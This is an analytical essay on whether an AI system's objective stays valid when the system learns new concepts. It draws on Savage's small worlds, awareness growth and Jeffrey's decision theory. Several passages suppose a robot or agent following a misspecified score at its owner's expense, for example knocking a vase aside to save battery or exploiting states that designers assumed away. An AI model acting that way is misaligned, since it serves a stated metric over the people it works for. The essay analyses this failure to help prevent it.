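# Whether an AI system's objective stays valid when the system learns concepts its designers did not use

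## The question, with a worked example

An AI system that chooses actions usually has an objective, which is a ranking or scoring of outcomes that its designers built or trained it to pursue. Designers state the objective in terms of things they can name and measure, such as clicks and viewing time for a recommendation system, or parcels moved and battery spent for a warehouse robot. These quantities are the designer's variables, and they cover a small part of what happens in the world. A system that learns also builds a model of its surroundings, and over time that model may include distinctions that nobody used when stating the objective. The question is whether the objective then still expresses what the designers wanted.

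Leonard Savage raised a version of this question in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and values. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he asked when a simplified "small world" can stand in for the whole decision. In AI, Peter de Blanc put the question in terms of ontologies in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is the set of things, states and distinctions it uses to model the world, and an ontology shift is a change in that set. Programmers can write a goal by hand only over an ontology they understand, typically one they designed. But an agent that never leaves that ontology is, in de Blanc's words, "not a very powerful agent", so anyone who wants a capable system should expect shifts.

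### What designers leave out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example, in which a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The paper explains that an objective about one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" over the rest. A penalty for breaking vases would protect the vase, but the robot could also short an electrical socket or chip a wall, and it may not be feasible to list in advance everything it could damage.

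Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalize the omission in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. People care about L attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. In their example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. These designers know what they left out. The harder case is a learned feature, a distinction that the system later draws and that its designers never considered.

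Some recent systems learn features in a way that people can observe. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026) gives a model a list of the objects in a video game, with their positions and sizes, and asks it to propose features that would help to reach a goal. Learning can also remove distinctions. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) prompts coding agents that play unfamiliar games to review their own model of the game and work out which parts of the "current ontology" they could drop. An objective that referred to one of the dropped parts would have a different problem from one that merely omits something.

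### Expected utility in plain words

Decision theorists describe a choice with a handful of terms. An *act* is something the agent can do. A *state* is a way the world might be that the agent does not control and may be unsure about. A *consequence*, or outcome, is what an act leads to in a given state. In the example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses, going for a stroll without an umbrella is an act, rain is a state, and a miserable wet stroll is the consequence of the two together. *Probability* measures the agent's confidence in each state, and *utility* measures how much the agent values each consequence. The *expected utility* of an act f is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by the probability of the state that would bring it about:

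U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) · P(s), summed over the states s.

The orthodox advice is to choose the act for which this number is highest.

Suppose designers score an office-cleaning robot by the units of dust it removes, minus 0.1 for every minute it spends. The robot has two plans for removing 10 units of dust from a room. The fast plan takes 10 minutes and scores 10 − 1 = 9. The slow plan takes 30 minutes and scores 10 − 3 = 7. In terms of dust and minutes, nothing is uncertain, and the robot should choose the fast plan.

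Savage's theory allows this kind of reasoning only if the description of each consequence includes everything that matters to its value. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, if lemonade is better on hot days than on cold ones, "I drink lemonade this weekend" is too coarse to have a single utility, and the consequence has to be "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather". Nearly every objective for a real machine fails this condition from the start. For example, "Ten units of dust removed in ten minutes" leaves out the vases, the sleeping cat and much else that matters.

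Decision theory gives little help in finding what a decision maker has left out. Dominitz and Manski (2025) stress in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that the decision maker has to specify the set of possible states in advance, so the theory deals with "known unknowns" and leaves "unknown unknowns" aside. A person comparing careers may likewise weigh salary, hours and prestige but overlook something that will turn out to matter. Steele and Stefánsson call this limited awareness in *Beyond Uncertainty*.

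### Refinement and expansion

Awareness growth means coming to consider possibilities one had not considered before. It differs from ordinary learning, in which the agent finds out which of the known possibilities is true. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, illustrates the difference with a friend, Jan, whose politics you are trying to guess. You give probability 3/12 to liberal, 2/12 to centrist and 7/12 to conservative. If you then learn that Jan isn't a conservative, a familiar rule is to keep the remaining probabilities in the same proportion, which gives 3/5 to liberal and 2/5 to centrist. But suppose you learn nothing about Jan and instead acquire a new concept, "leftist". You can't apply that rule, because you never gave the new possibility a probability.

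Awareness can grow in two ways. *Refinement* splits a possibility that the agent already recognised into finer ones, as when someone who sorted people into left and right starts dividing each side into libertarians and authoritarians. *Expansion* adds a possibility that the old model did not contain, such as "leftist" for someone who knew only liberals, centrists and conservatives. *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2022) makes the same distinction in terms of variables, which suits a robot better. Refinement adds a new variable, and expansion adds a new value to a variable the agent already had. The cleaning robot's awareness grows by refinement if it learns to tell intact vases from broken ones, because the old outcome "10 units of dust in 10 minutes" then divides into one version with the vase whole and one with it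 in pieces. Its awareness grows by expansion if it has sorted patches of floor into dusty and clean and then meets one that is under water.

The same change can be described as either expansion or refinement. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, Chloé de Canson (2024) considers someone who has received a wrapped book, thinks it must be a novel or a collection of poems, and has never heard of short stories. Learning about short stories seems to expand this person's model, but if the model already had a catch-all entry for "something else", short stories were part of that entry and the person has only split it. De Canson argues that every case of awareness growth can be described this way, and Steele and Stefánsson agree that, formally, an agent who anticipates expansion is anticipating a refinement of its catch-all.

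The distinction between refinement and expansion still matters to a designer. After a refinement, each finer case at least keeps the score of the coarse case it came from, whereas after an expansion a new case may have no score, or only one that nobody intended. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how this happens in simulated environments. Designers leave constraints implicit because a human player would respect them through common sense, and agents then discover states that the software allows but that violate the designers' assumptions.

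### Three things "valid" can mean

People who disagree about whether an objective stays valid when a system learns new concepts are sometimes asking different questions. One is whether the objective is still defined, so that someone could compute it in the new terms. Another is whether it still matches what the designers want across the finer possibilities that the new concepts distinguish. A third is only whether following it still leads to the right act. An objective can fail one of these tests and pass another, as the cleaning robot shows.

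Suppose the robot has learned to tell intact vases from broken ones, and that the owner would subtract 10 points for a broken vase, on the same scale as the dust. Assume also that the designers want what the owner wants. The stated score is still defined, because the robot's model still includes dust and minutes. But it no longer matches the owner's preferences once outcomes also specify whether the vase is broken. A fast clean scores 9 either way, while the owner would give it 9 if the vase is intact and −1 if it is broken.

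Whether the robot's recommendation is still right depends on how likely each plan is to break a vase. Suppose the fast plan breaks one with probability 0.3 and the slow plan never does. The owner's expected utility for the fast plan is then 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × (−1) = 6, while the slow plan stays at 7, so the robot is recommending the wrong plan. If both plans carry a 0.3 risk, each loses 3 points, which leaves the fast plan at 6 and the slow plan at 4, and the fast plan is still better.

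| Plan | Stated score | Owner's value if only the fast plan risks the vase | Owner's value if both plans carry the same risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Slow | 7 | 7 | 4 |

The general rule for this example is short. The fast plan starts 2 points ahead and loses 10 points for every unit of extra risk it carries, so its lead is 2 − 10 × (risk of the fast plan − risk of the slow plan). The lead disappears when the gap in risk reaches 0.2. The size of the risk as such doesn't matter to the choice, which is why a room full of fragile things need not upset the ranking, while one vase beside the fast route can. (This assumes that a broken vase costs 10 whatever else happens in the room, which is the sort of assumption about omitted variables that can fail.)

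When both plans are equally risky, then, the objective fails on agreement but passes on the act, since it values the plans differently from the owner but still picks the one the owner prefers. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a similar situation, in which a user learns that a system has bad side effects, sees that they are unavoidable and accepts the system as it is. The paper concludes that this cannot be called a value alignment problem. That seems right as long as the side effects are unavoidable, but whether they are depends on which acts are available. Suppose the robot could also wait 25 minutes for somebody to move the vase, then do the fast clean. This third plan takes 35 minutes and scores 6.5, the lowest stated score of the three. But it is the best plan for the owner, who values it at 6.5 because it carries no risk, against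 6 and 4 for the other two. The objective and the owner disagreed about vases from the start, but this did no harm until the robot had an option that the owner ranked first and the objective ranked last.

Agreement doesn't guarantee the right act either. Suppose the designers add the vase to the score with the correct penalty, but the robot estimates the risk of the fast plan at 0.1 when it is 0.3. It calculates 9 − 1 = 8, compares that with 7, and chooses the fast plan. Amodei and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of accident, in which the formal objective is correct but the system's beliefs are poor. The distinction matters here because a learned feature brings new probabilities as well as new values, and the robot may have had little practice at estimating those probabilities.

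The remaining kind of failure, where the objective is no longer defined, requires an ontology shift that replaces old terms. De Blanc's example is an agent that uses classical physics and whose goal is to hold a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers specified through the movement of atoms. If quantum mechanics replaces its physics, the new ontology may contain no reference to atoms. The cleaning robot could have a milder problem. Suppose its new model of the floor represents particles by size, weight and stickiness, and nothing in the model corresponds to "dust". Until someone decides whether pollen or spilled sugar counts as dust, "dust removed" has no value. But the choice between two acts can still be clear when the objective is undefined. If both of the robot's plans pick up exactly the same particles, they get the same dust score under any definition, and the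 fast plan is still better because it takes less time (again ignoring vases).

### Seven answers

The main answers differ over which of these failures to worry about and who should repair them. Savage holds that the score for dust and minutes is a sound guide when the simplified problem's probabilities and utilities match those of the full problem, which includes vases. For Richard Jeffrey, a later decision theorist, the value of "the robot does the fast clean" is always an average over the more specific ways it could go, so distinguishing whole from broken vases need not change the plan's value. Under a conservative answer, the agent keeps its old preferences where they applied and extends them by rule to whatever it has become aware of. The translation answer is to look for a mapping from the new ontology back to the old one, so that the robot can score a floor full of particles by finding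 which old state it corresponds to. Those who expect shared concepts think that a system with a good model of the world will contain something close to "dust" and "vase" anyway, because the world makes those concepts useful. On the open-objective answer, the robot should treat its score as incomplete evidence of what the owner wants and ask about vases once it can see them. The constructivist answer is that the owner may have had no preference about this vase until the question came up, in which case there was no fuller preference for the score to match.

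## Savage's answer: a simplified decision is sound when it mirrors the full one

Savage started from a fiction that he admitted was extreme, in which a person has only one decision to make, how to live. In principle, the person could make it once by choosing a plan that covers every contingency. The grand world is that full problem, with every relevant distinction drawn. Savage called choosing such a plan "utterly ridiculous" and thought that people couldn't even plan a picnic that way. Instead, they mark off a small problem and treat it as complete, and Savage asks in section 5.5 of his book when this is sound. He was writing about people, but designers also mark off a small problem when they state an objective over a few chosen variables.

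### Jones and the convertible

In Savage's example, a man called Jones can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money and go without a car. Savage pointed out that none of these options is a sure thing, although in the simplest analysis all three are, and Jones only has to know which he likes best. The convertible is more fragile than the sedan, and it makes up for this only if Jones gets the long vacation he hopes for in a warm and scenic part of the country. If illness in the family brings on a financial emergency, he would be better off with no car. If inflation is heavy, he will be glad he put his money into almost anything durable.

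So "Jones has the convertible" covers many possible futures, some much better than others. Each of Jones's three prizes is therefore an act in the grand world, because what it leads to depends on the state. Savage thought a truly sure consequence is "an idealization that can perhaps never be well approximated", and he proposed letting uncertain acts stand in for consequences in small problems. The cleaning robot's designers did this without noticing when they gave "10 units of dust in 10 minutes" a score of 9, since the vase is broken in some of the futures this phrase covers.

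Savage then gave Jones a choice between lottery tickets. Each ticket wins him nothing, the sedan, the convertible or the thousand dollars, depending on the draw. The simplified problem describes the draw but leaves out the vacation, the illness and the inflation, which affect how much the prizes are worth to him.

### How a small world fits inside the grand one

Sorting the states of the grand world into groups produces a small world, in which each group is a single state. Savage illustrates this with a dozen eggs, any of which may be rotten. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg needs two states, and "the brown egg is rotten" covers 2,048 states of the full dozen.

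Savage next chooses a finite list of grand-world acts, such as owning the convertible, and treats them as the small-world consequences. A small-world act, such as holding a particular ticket, assigns one of these consequences to each group of grand-world states. In any grand-world state, the ticket is worth whatever the prize it assigns to that state's group is worth in that state. Every small-world act therefore corresponds to exactly one grand-world act, and Jones prefers one ticket to another if and only if he prefers the first ticket's grand-world act to the second's.

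Savage said explicitly that a small world of this kind neglects distinctions between states but doesn't leave out any states. His answer therefore covers refinement, as with the vases, but it covers expansion, as with the flooded floor, only if the designers had already put floods into some group.

Savage's theory rests on seven postulates about preference. Anyone who satisfies them chooses as if maximizing expected utility, for some set of probabilities and utilities. A small world that satisfies the postulates is a pseudo-microcosm. It is a microcosm if its probabilities and utilities also agree with those of the grand world. The utilities agree when the number assigned to "the convertible", for example, is the probability-weighted average value of owning it across vacations, illnesses and everything else.

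Three of the postulates hold automatically in any small world built this way. Two more are easy to arrange. Jones has to prefer some prize to some other, and the small world has to be divisible into very improbable events, which a designer can manage by adding coin tosses. The last two are more demanding. One requires Jones to rank the prizes the same way whatever number is drawn, so that learning the number never turns a preference for the convertible into a preference for the sedan. The other requires that if Jones would rather have a prize depend on one event than on another, he chooses the same event when the prize is different.

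### The utility carries over, but the probability may not

Take two prizes, g and h, where h is better on average, and a ticket that pays h if event B happens and g if it doesn't. Write E(h) for the expected value of a prize in the grand world, E(h | B) for its expected value given that B happens, and P for the grand world's probabilities. The ticket is worth

E(g) + E(h − g | B) · P(B).

The first term is the value of having g whatever happens, and the second is what the holder gains by getting h instead when B happens. Someone who works only inside the small world has a single utility for each prize and a probability Q for each event, and would calculate the ticket's value as E(g) + E(h − g) · Q(B). The two calculations agree only if

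Q(B) = E(h − g | B) · P(B) / E(h − g).

This is Savage's formula for the probabilities of a pseudo-microcosm. He showed that with this Q, every small-world act gets its correct value when the utility of each prize is the prize's expected value in the grand world. The utility therefore carries over in any pseudo-microcosm, which Savage found "somewhat surprising". But the probability carries over, with Q(B) equal to P(B), only when E(h − g | B) = E(h − g), meaning that the average advantage of h over g is the same if B happens as it is overall.

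Savage used a square to show that this condition can fail. Each state of the grand world is a point (x, y) in a square with sides of length 1, and the probability of a region is its area. The small world includes only x, so each of its states is a vertical line. Each prize is either nothing or a multiple of the same positive quantity h(x, y). The true probability density is 1 at every x, but Q's density at x is the average of h along the vertical line at x, divided by the average of h over the whole square.

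If h is 1 + 2x, the prize is worth more towards the right, and Q gives the right half of the square a probability of 0.625 when the true figure is 0.5. If h is 1 + 2y, the average along every vertical line is 2, and Q is accurate. Here the omitted variable y can triple the value of the prize, from 1 to 3, but the small world is still a microcosm because y makes the same difference at every x. An omitted variable can therefore greatly change the value of the prizes without making Q inaccurate, as long as it doesn't make them more valuable in some small-world states than in others.

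### A machine with the right odds and the wrong answer

Savage's equations have a consequence for AI systems, though he wasn't writing about machines. Suppose an AI system shops for Jones. Let B be the event that he gets his vacation, which has a probability of 0.5. A convertible is worth 8 to him if he gets the vacation and 2 if he doesn't, so it is worth 5 on average. Having no car is worth 0 either way. One dealer offers a convertible that Jones will receive only if he gets the vacation. Another offers one that he will receive only if he doesn't.

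The first offer is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4 to Jones, and the second is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. The formula gives Q(B) = 8 × 0.5 / 5 = 0.8, so the small-world calculation values both offers correctly, at 5 × 0.8 = 4 and 5 × 0.2 = 1. Now suppose the system's objective lists the convertible at its correct average value of 5, and the system has learned to forecast Jones's vacations and gives B its correct probability of 0.5. It then values both offers at 5 × 0.5 = 2.5.

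| Offer | Worth to Jones | Utility 5 with Q | Utility 5 with the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible if he gets the vacation | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Convertible if he doesn't | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

The system is indifferent between the two offers, even though one is worth four times as much as the other. Neither of the numbers it used is wrong by itself. If the better offer costs 1 and the worse one is free, the system takes the free one, and Jones gets a net value of 1 instead of 3.

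A system could end up with this combination through what looks like good engineering. Savage's method derives both beliefs and utilities from a person's choices. If engineers applied it to Jones's choices between offers like these, they would conclude that he values the car at 5 and thinks the vacation is 80 per cent likely. They might then keep the utility and replace his apparently overoptimistic 80 per cent with an accurate forecast. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses the same division for a robot that is supposed to maximize a human's preferences, separating them into beliefs about the state of the world and tastes about outcomes. It notes that the separation assumes state independence, meaning that the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on the state. Jones's convertible violates this assumption, but engineers couldn't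 tell that from his choices between the two offers.

This is also a case where learning a new distinction causes the problem. Before the system could connect anything to Jones's vacation, it could only choose whether to buy the car, and 5 was the right number for that choice. The number became misleading once the system learned to predict the vacation and could choose between purchases that depended on it.

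The designers could repair the calculation in two ways. They could split the outcome, listing the convertible at 8 with a vacation and at 2 without one, which gives the right values with the true probability. But they would have to know that vacations matter. Or they could have the system use a probability of 0.8 instead of the true 0.5. This works for convertibles, but the forecast is false, so the system would be too willing to pay for a hotel that Jones can't cancel.

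Sometimes asking a person enough questions about his other preferences would reveal the problem. Suppose the sedan is worth 3 to Jones with or without a vacation. If he learns that the vacation is off, he will switch from preferring the convertible to preferring the sedan, which violates the postulate about the order of prizes. Or suppose there is a cash prize worth 1 to him either way. Jones would much rather win a convertible if the vacation happens than if it falls through, but he wouldn't care which of the two outcomes won him the cash, which violates the postulate about bets. In both cases the small world isn't even a pseudo-microcosm.

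The mismatch goes unnoticed when all the stakes change in the same proportion. Savage's equations imply that in a pseudo-microcosm, an event B multiplies the average difference between any two prizes by the same factor, Q(B)/P(B). Here that factor is 1.6 if Jones gets his vacation and 0.4 if he doesn't. If every prize on offer follows this pattern, no choice between tickets will distinguish a man who thinks the vacation is 80 per cent likely from one who thinks it is 50 per cent likely but gets more out of cars when he is on vacation.

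All of this assumes that the objective gets at least the average right. Savage's construction guarantees this, because he defined preferences in the small world by preferences in the grand one. Designers who write a score by hand have no such guarantee. The cleaning robot's designers scored the fast clean at 9 when it was worth only 6 to the owner. Savage's theorem identifies the number they should have used, but they could calculate it only if they knew what they had left out.

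### Who can check the condition?

Savage wasn't satisfied with his own condition, which he wrote "seems incapable of verification without taking the grand world much too seriously". To check that E(h − g | B) equals E(h − g), someone has to know how the value of the prizes varies with everything the small world leaves out, and the purpose of a small world was to avoid having to know that.

Savage looked for a way around this. If the values of two prizes never vary, the difference between them is the same whatever happens, so the condition holds for that pair. One such pair is enough in a pseudo-microcosm, because the same factor applies to every pair, and for this pair it must be 1. Designers who could find two outcomes of fixed value could use them to calibrate everything else. But Jones had no prize of fixed value, and even his thousand dollars could lose value to inflation. Savage admitted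 that using the idea of an absolute consequence, one whose value never varies, means taking the grand world "pretty seriously", and said that a conversation with Francesco Brambilla had forced the point into his "reluctant mind".

Later work reduces the demand but doesn't remove it. Savage's proof needs a constant act for every consequence, meaning an act that leads to that consequence in every state. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, give the example of someone who plans to fly to a nearby city. If the flight is cancelled, no act can lead to "arrived by plane", so that consequence has no constant act. They prove that two constant acts of different value are enough to assign utilities, as long as each act has only finitely many possible outcomes, but someone still has to find those two. Savage also needed two fixed points to make the small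 world's probabilities agree with the grand world's.

The condition clearly holds in some cases, such as Savage's example of a lottery that draws numbered tickets from a drum. The value of a car to Jones doesn't depend on which numbers come up, unless he or someone he deals with holds tickets. The draw is thus statistically independent of the value of the prizes, which implies the condition. Savage thought the risk of mistaking a pseudo-microcosm for a real one was remote, but he considered the lack of a usable test "ground for caution".

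His confidence is reasonable for lotteries, but it transfers poorly to learned features. People design lottery drums to give results unrelated to anything else. A system usually learns a feature because the feature helps predict something, and if that something affects the value of the outcomes, independence fails. The vacation in Jones's case is much more like a learned feature than a lottery number.

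### Binmore on large worlds

Some readers of Savage set a stricter limit than the condition on Q. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) argues that Savage meant his theory only for small worlds and that economists have since applied it everywhere. He compares this with using Euclid's geometry on the surface of the earth. The angles of a small triangle on the ground add up to almost exactly 180 degrees, but those of a very large one add up to much more.

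Binmore notes that Savage's postulates require consistency but not accurate probabilities. He argues that consistency is worth having when it results from looking ahead. In his example, Alice considers every possible course of events and what she would believe after each. Her first answers will conflict, so she adjusts them until they are consistent. A single set of starting probabilities then generates them all through Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. Because she has already done the thinking, the rule only saves her from memorizing her answers.

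In a large world, Alice can't finish considering every possibility in advance. Binmore doesn't think anyone would blame Newton for failing to consider that speeds near the speed of light don't simply add up. If something happens that Alice never considered, she would be foolish to update mechanically instead of thinking again. An AI system's designers are in a similar position when the system learns a feature. They could claim to have looked ahead only if they had considered every distinction the system might learn to draw.

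Binmore also proposes that, after such a surprise, Alice should keep her old probabilities for the old events and give each new event a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the probability of the largest old event that lies wholly inside the new one, and the upper bound is the probability of the smallest old event that contains it. For example, if an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 others that are black or white in an unknown proportion, red has a probability of 1/3, "not red" has a probability of 2/3, and white has bounds of 0 and 2/3. Similarly, if a robot gives "this patch is dusty" a probability of 0.4 and then acquires the concept of pollen, "this patch is dusty with pollen" gets bounds of 0 and 0.4. Alice then values a gamble using an average of the two bounds. This method estimates how likely the new events are, but somebody still has to decide how much it matters whether the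 dust is pollen.

Binmore reads Savage somewhat loosely. He reports Savage as saying that it would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside a small world, but in Savage's book those words describe planning a whole life in advance. The two also mean different things by "small". *Making decisions in large worlds*, another statement of Binmore's view, counts a world as small if it is always feasible to look before you leap. Savage's small world is a coarse grouping of the grand one, however much detail it hides. Binmore counts games as small worlds almost by definition, while Savage gave chess as an example of something nobody could plan out completely. This difference matters for AI because a problem can look small by Binmore's standard and still fail Savage's. For example, the choice involving two offers and one convertible was about as simple as a choice can be,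 yet the system got it wrong.

### The limit applied to AI

Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, applies Binmore's limit to machines. AI researchers have built much of their field on expected utility, under names such as reward function and loss function. Naudé reasons that if expected utility suits only small worlds, then systems that use it can work only there. In this account, the AI systems of 2023 were all narrow ones, such as chatbots and search engines, which could weigh consequences in advance but could not handle situations they had not foreseen. Naudé concludes that alignment may be a less urgent worry for such systems, and that "safety" would be a better name for the problems they do cause.

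The description of AI is out of date, since general-purpose agents now take on tasks that nobody listed in advance. If the rest of the argument is right, this change reverses its conclusion, because decision theory gives less support to the designers' objective the further a system moves beyond a narrow domain. The conclusion was doubtful even for narrow systems, since the box-moving robot has only one task and its objective still leaves out the vase. Naudé quotes an earlier author's remark that humans care about many features of the environment that are hard to capture in a simple utility function. Restricting a system to one task reduces the number of things it can damage, but it doesn't make the designers' small world a microcosm.

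### Does any theory escape?

Using something other than expected utility in AI systems wouldn't help, the philosopher Greco (2023) argues in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*. He was responding to *Conviction Narrative Theory*, a psychological account on which people under radical uncertainty, with no basis for assigning probabilities, choose by using stories about how things will go. Its proponents argued that probabilistic methods can't cope with such situations because nobody could list all the outcomes and all the relevant evidence. Greco calls this a double standard, since nobody could survey all the possible stories either, and the theory becomes workable only after some rule of thumb has reduced them to a few. If that simplification is allowed, expected utility may also start from a short list of states.

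Greco connects this difficulty to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how an agent finds a description of its situation with enough relevant information to be useful but compact enough to work with. An agent has to solve this problem before it applies any decision rule. Savage wrote that he couldn't formulate criteria for selecting small worlds and suspected that selecting them was a matter of judgment and experience.

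In *Narratives, Probabilities, and the Currency of Thought*, Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett, who are proponents of the theory, accept in principle that probabilistic theories are as entitled to use rules of thumb as their own theory is. They also concede that they haven't explained in detail where the candidate stories come from. They remain sceptical of probabilities under radical uncertainty because they think there is then no correct probability for a rule of thumb to approximate.

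Greco seems right about selecting a small world. A designer who replaced expected utility with stories or fixed rules would still have to choose what to describe, and could still leave out the vase. But his reply covers only part of what Savage found. The error about Jones's convertible came from a further step, in which the value of the car and the chance of a vacation were estimated separately and then multiplied. A theory can avoid that step by directly valuing "Jones has the convertible and gets his vacation", as Richard Jeffrey's does.

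## Jeffrey's answer: a coarse value is an average over finer possibilities

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey replaced Savage's separate lists of acts, states and consequences with a single collection of propositions, which are statements that may be true or false. In his theory, everything an agent can believe or want is a proposition, such as "It rains", "Jones has the convertible" or "the robot does the fast clean", and each proposition has both a probability and a desirability. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true. Mathematicians call such a collection an algebra, because joining its members with "and", "or" and "not" always gives another member.

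The desirability of a proposition A is the average desirability of the ways A could be true, where each way counts in proportion to its probability if A is true:

Des(A) = Σ P(X | A) · Des(A and X), summed over the ways X.

The ways can be any set of possibilities that don't overlap and together cover every case. For example, "Jones takes the first offer" could be true with a vacation, when he gets a convertible worth 8 to him, or without a vacation, when he gets nothing. The formula uses the true probability of a vacation, 0.5, and correctly values the offer at 0.5 × 8 = 4.

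The probabilities in the formula also depend on the act, which suits the cleaning robot because its fast plan is more likely to break the vase than its slow one. Savage's theory needs states whose probabilities don't depend on the agent's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit, who therefore can't treat length of life as a state and has to use something like the body's susceptibility to smoke. The robot's designers would likewise have to replace "the vase breaks" with "the vase would fall if something brushed against it".

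### Dividing the problem differently

The owner's value of 6 for the fast clean was an average of 9 for an intact vase, with probability 0.7, and −1 for a broken one, with probability 0.3. Suppose the robot now learns to notice whether the cat wakes up. If the vase survives, the cat wakes half the time, and the owner values the clean at 10 if the cat sleeps and 8 if it wakes. The average over the three possible outcomes is 0.35 × 10 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.3 × (−1), which is still 6.

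This works for any further distinction Y. The probability of X given A, multiplied by the probability of Y given A and X, is the probability of both X and Y given A. Replacing the value of "A and X" with an average over finer cases therefore leaves the total unchanged. Decision theorists call this property partition invariance. In *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, Joyce (2000) argues that every reasonable theory of choice must have it, because people only face small-world decisions. Savage's formula is guaranteed to give correct values only in the grand world, so he had to worry about pseudo-microcosms.

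Joyce does not accept Jeffrey's original rule for choosing acts, however. That rule favours the act that would be the best news, even if the act does nothing to cause the good result. Suppose the robot has mostly used its slow plan in rooms without vases. Learning that it cleaned slowly is then evidence that no vase was broken, though slowness may not have protected any. Causal decision theorists replace P(X | A) with the probability of X on the supposition that the agent does A, and Joyce shows how to write their theory so that it is partition invariant too.

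Theories that give extra weight to risk can lose the property. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, a cautious agent starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. (The square is Buchak's running example, and other functions are possible.) In *Risk writ large* (2017), Thoma and Weisberg apply this to a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2, which has a value of (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. They then merge the two lower outcomes into one, an even chance of 0 or 1, with a risk-weighted value of (1/2)² = 1/4. The merged gamble gives 1/4 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, so its value is 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9. Merging therefore lowers the risk-weighted value, while ordinary expected utility is 1 both times.

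Buchak accepts that her theory therefore applies only to the grand world, where outcomes specify everything the agent cares about. Thoma and Weisberg think this restriction undermines the main argument for her theory. Many people prefer a sure million dollars to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. Expected utility theory forbids this combination, while Buchak's theory allows it, valuing the sure million at 1 and the first gamble at 0.9901. But a life with a million dollars can still go well or badly. When Thoma and Weisberg add a modest amount of this uncertainty to every outcome, the value of the sure million falls to about 0.887 and that of the gamble to about 0.900, so even the cautious agent prefers the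 gamble. They found settings that restore the usual preferences, but considered those settings implausible.

The same problem would arise for a robot whose designers made it cautious in this way. Its ranking of two plans could change once it began to count broken vases as a separate outcome, even if every coarse score had been correct.

### Richness and austerity

In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an Alignment Forum post, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) defend Jeffrey's framework with two requirements, which they call richness and austerity. Richness means that the model should contain every proposition the agent can entertain, including propositions about itself. Austerity means that the model should leave out whatever the agent considers impossible. They want both because an agent is part of the physical world, and its model of the world should have room for the agent.

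They argue that Savage's framework meets neither requirement. Its states describe only what the agent doesn't control, so "I will do the fast clean" has no probability. It also requires preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states, including an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. More detailed consequences make this problem worse. For example, once "a convertible with a vacation" is a separate outcome, Jones must rank an act that gives him this outcome when he has no vacation.

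A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* replied that Jeffrey's framework is more demanding in another way, since the agent must have preferences over a whole structured algebra. They also thought that Savage's framework could be made rich by broadening what counts as a state or an act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi argued that probabilities for one's own acts make no sense, while Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz defended them as meaningful and often necessary. The notes also say that a result like Savage's is possible without the strange acts. Jeffrey's advantage therefore seems to be mostly convenience, though a large one for a system that keeps learning distinctions.

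Ethan Bolker proved that preferences fit Jeffrey's formula if they satisfy certain conditions, the most important being that "A or B" never ranks above both A and B or below both. But more than one assignment of probabilities and desirabilities will usually fit the same preferences. For instance, suppose someone gives a vacation a probability of 0.5, and values taking it at 1 and not taking it at −1. Bolker's equations imply that the same preferences also fit a probability of 0.75 with values of 1 and −3. Engineers who infer an objective from a person's choices would thus again be unable to separate what the person wants from what the person expects. Joyce's solution is to put conditions directly on the person's beliefs as well as on the preferences.

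### A correct forecast and a bad target

Jeffrey's formula gives designers a reason not to worry about learned features. Suppose they give "room cleaned" a score of 7 and leaving the room alone a score of 0. In 90 per cent of cleanings, a vase in the room survives and the result is worth 8 to the owner. In the other 10 per cent, the vase breaks and the result is worth −2. The average is 7.2 − 0.2 = 7, so the designers' score is exactly right, even if they never thought about vases. If the system learns to tell the two cases apart, 7 remains just as good an estimate of what a cleaning is worth.

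But suppose the system can also choose between careful and careless cleanings. If the objective gives 7 to any cleaned room, both get the same score, and any small advantage can decide which one the system chooses. If knocking the vase aside saves some battery, the system may do that every time, and each cleaning will be worth −2. The 7 therefore fails as a target once the system decides how cleanings go, even though it was correct as a forecast.

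Under Jeffrey's theory, the 7 can change. Schwarz explains in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that the desirability of a coarse proposition changes with the probabilities of the ways it could be true, even if the value of each fully specific possibility stays the same. Here the correct value is 8 − 10p, where p is the chance of a broken vase, so it is 7 when p is 0.1 and 3 when p is 0.5. A fixed number is therefore not enough once the system controls p.

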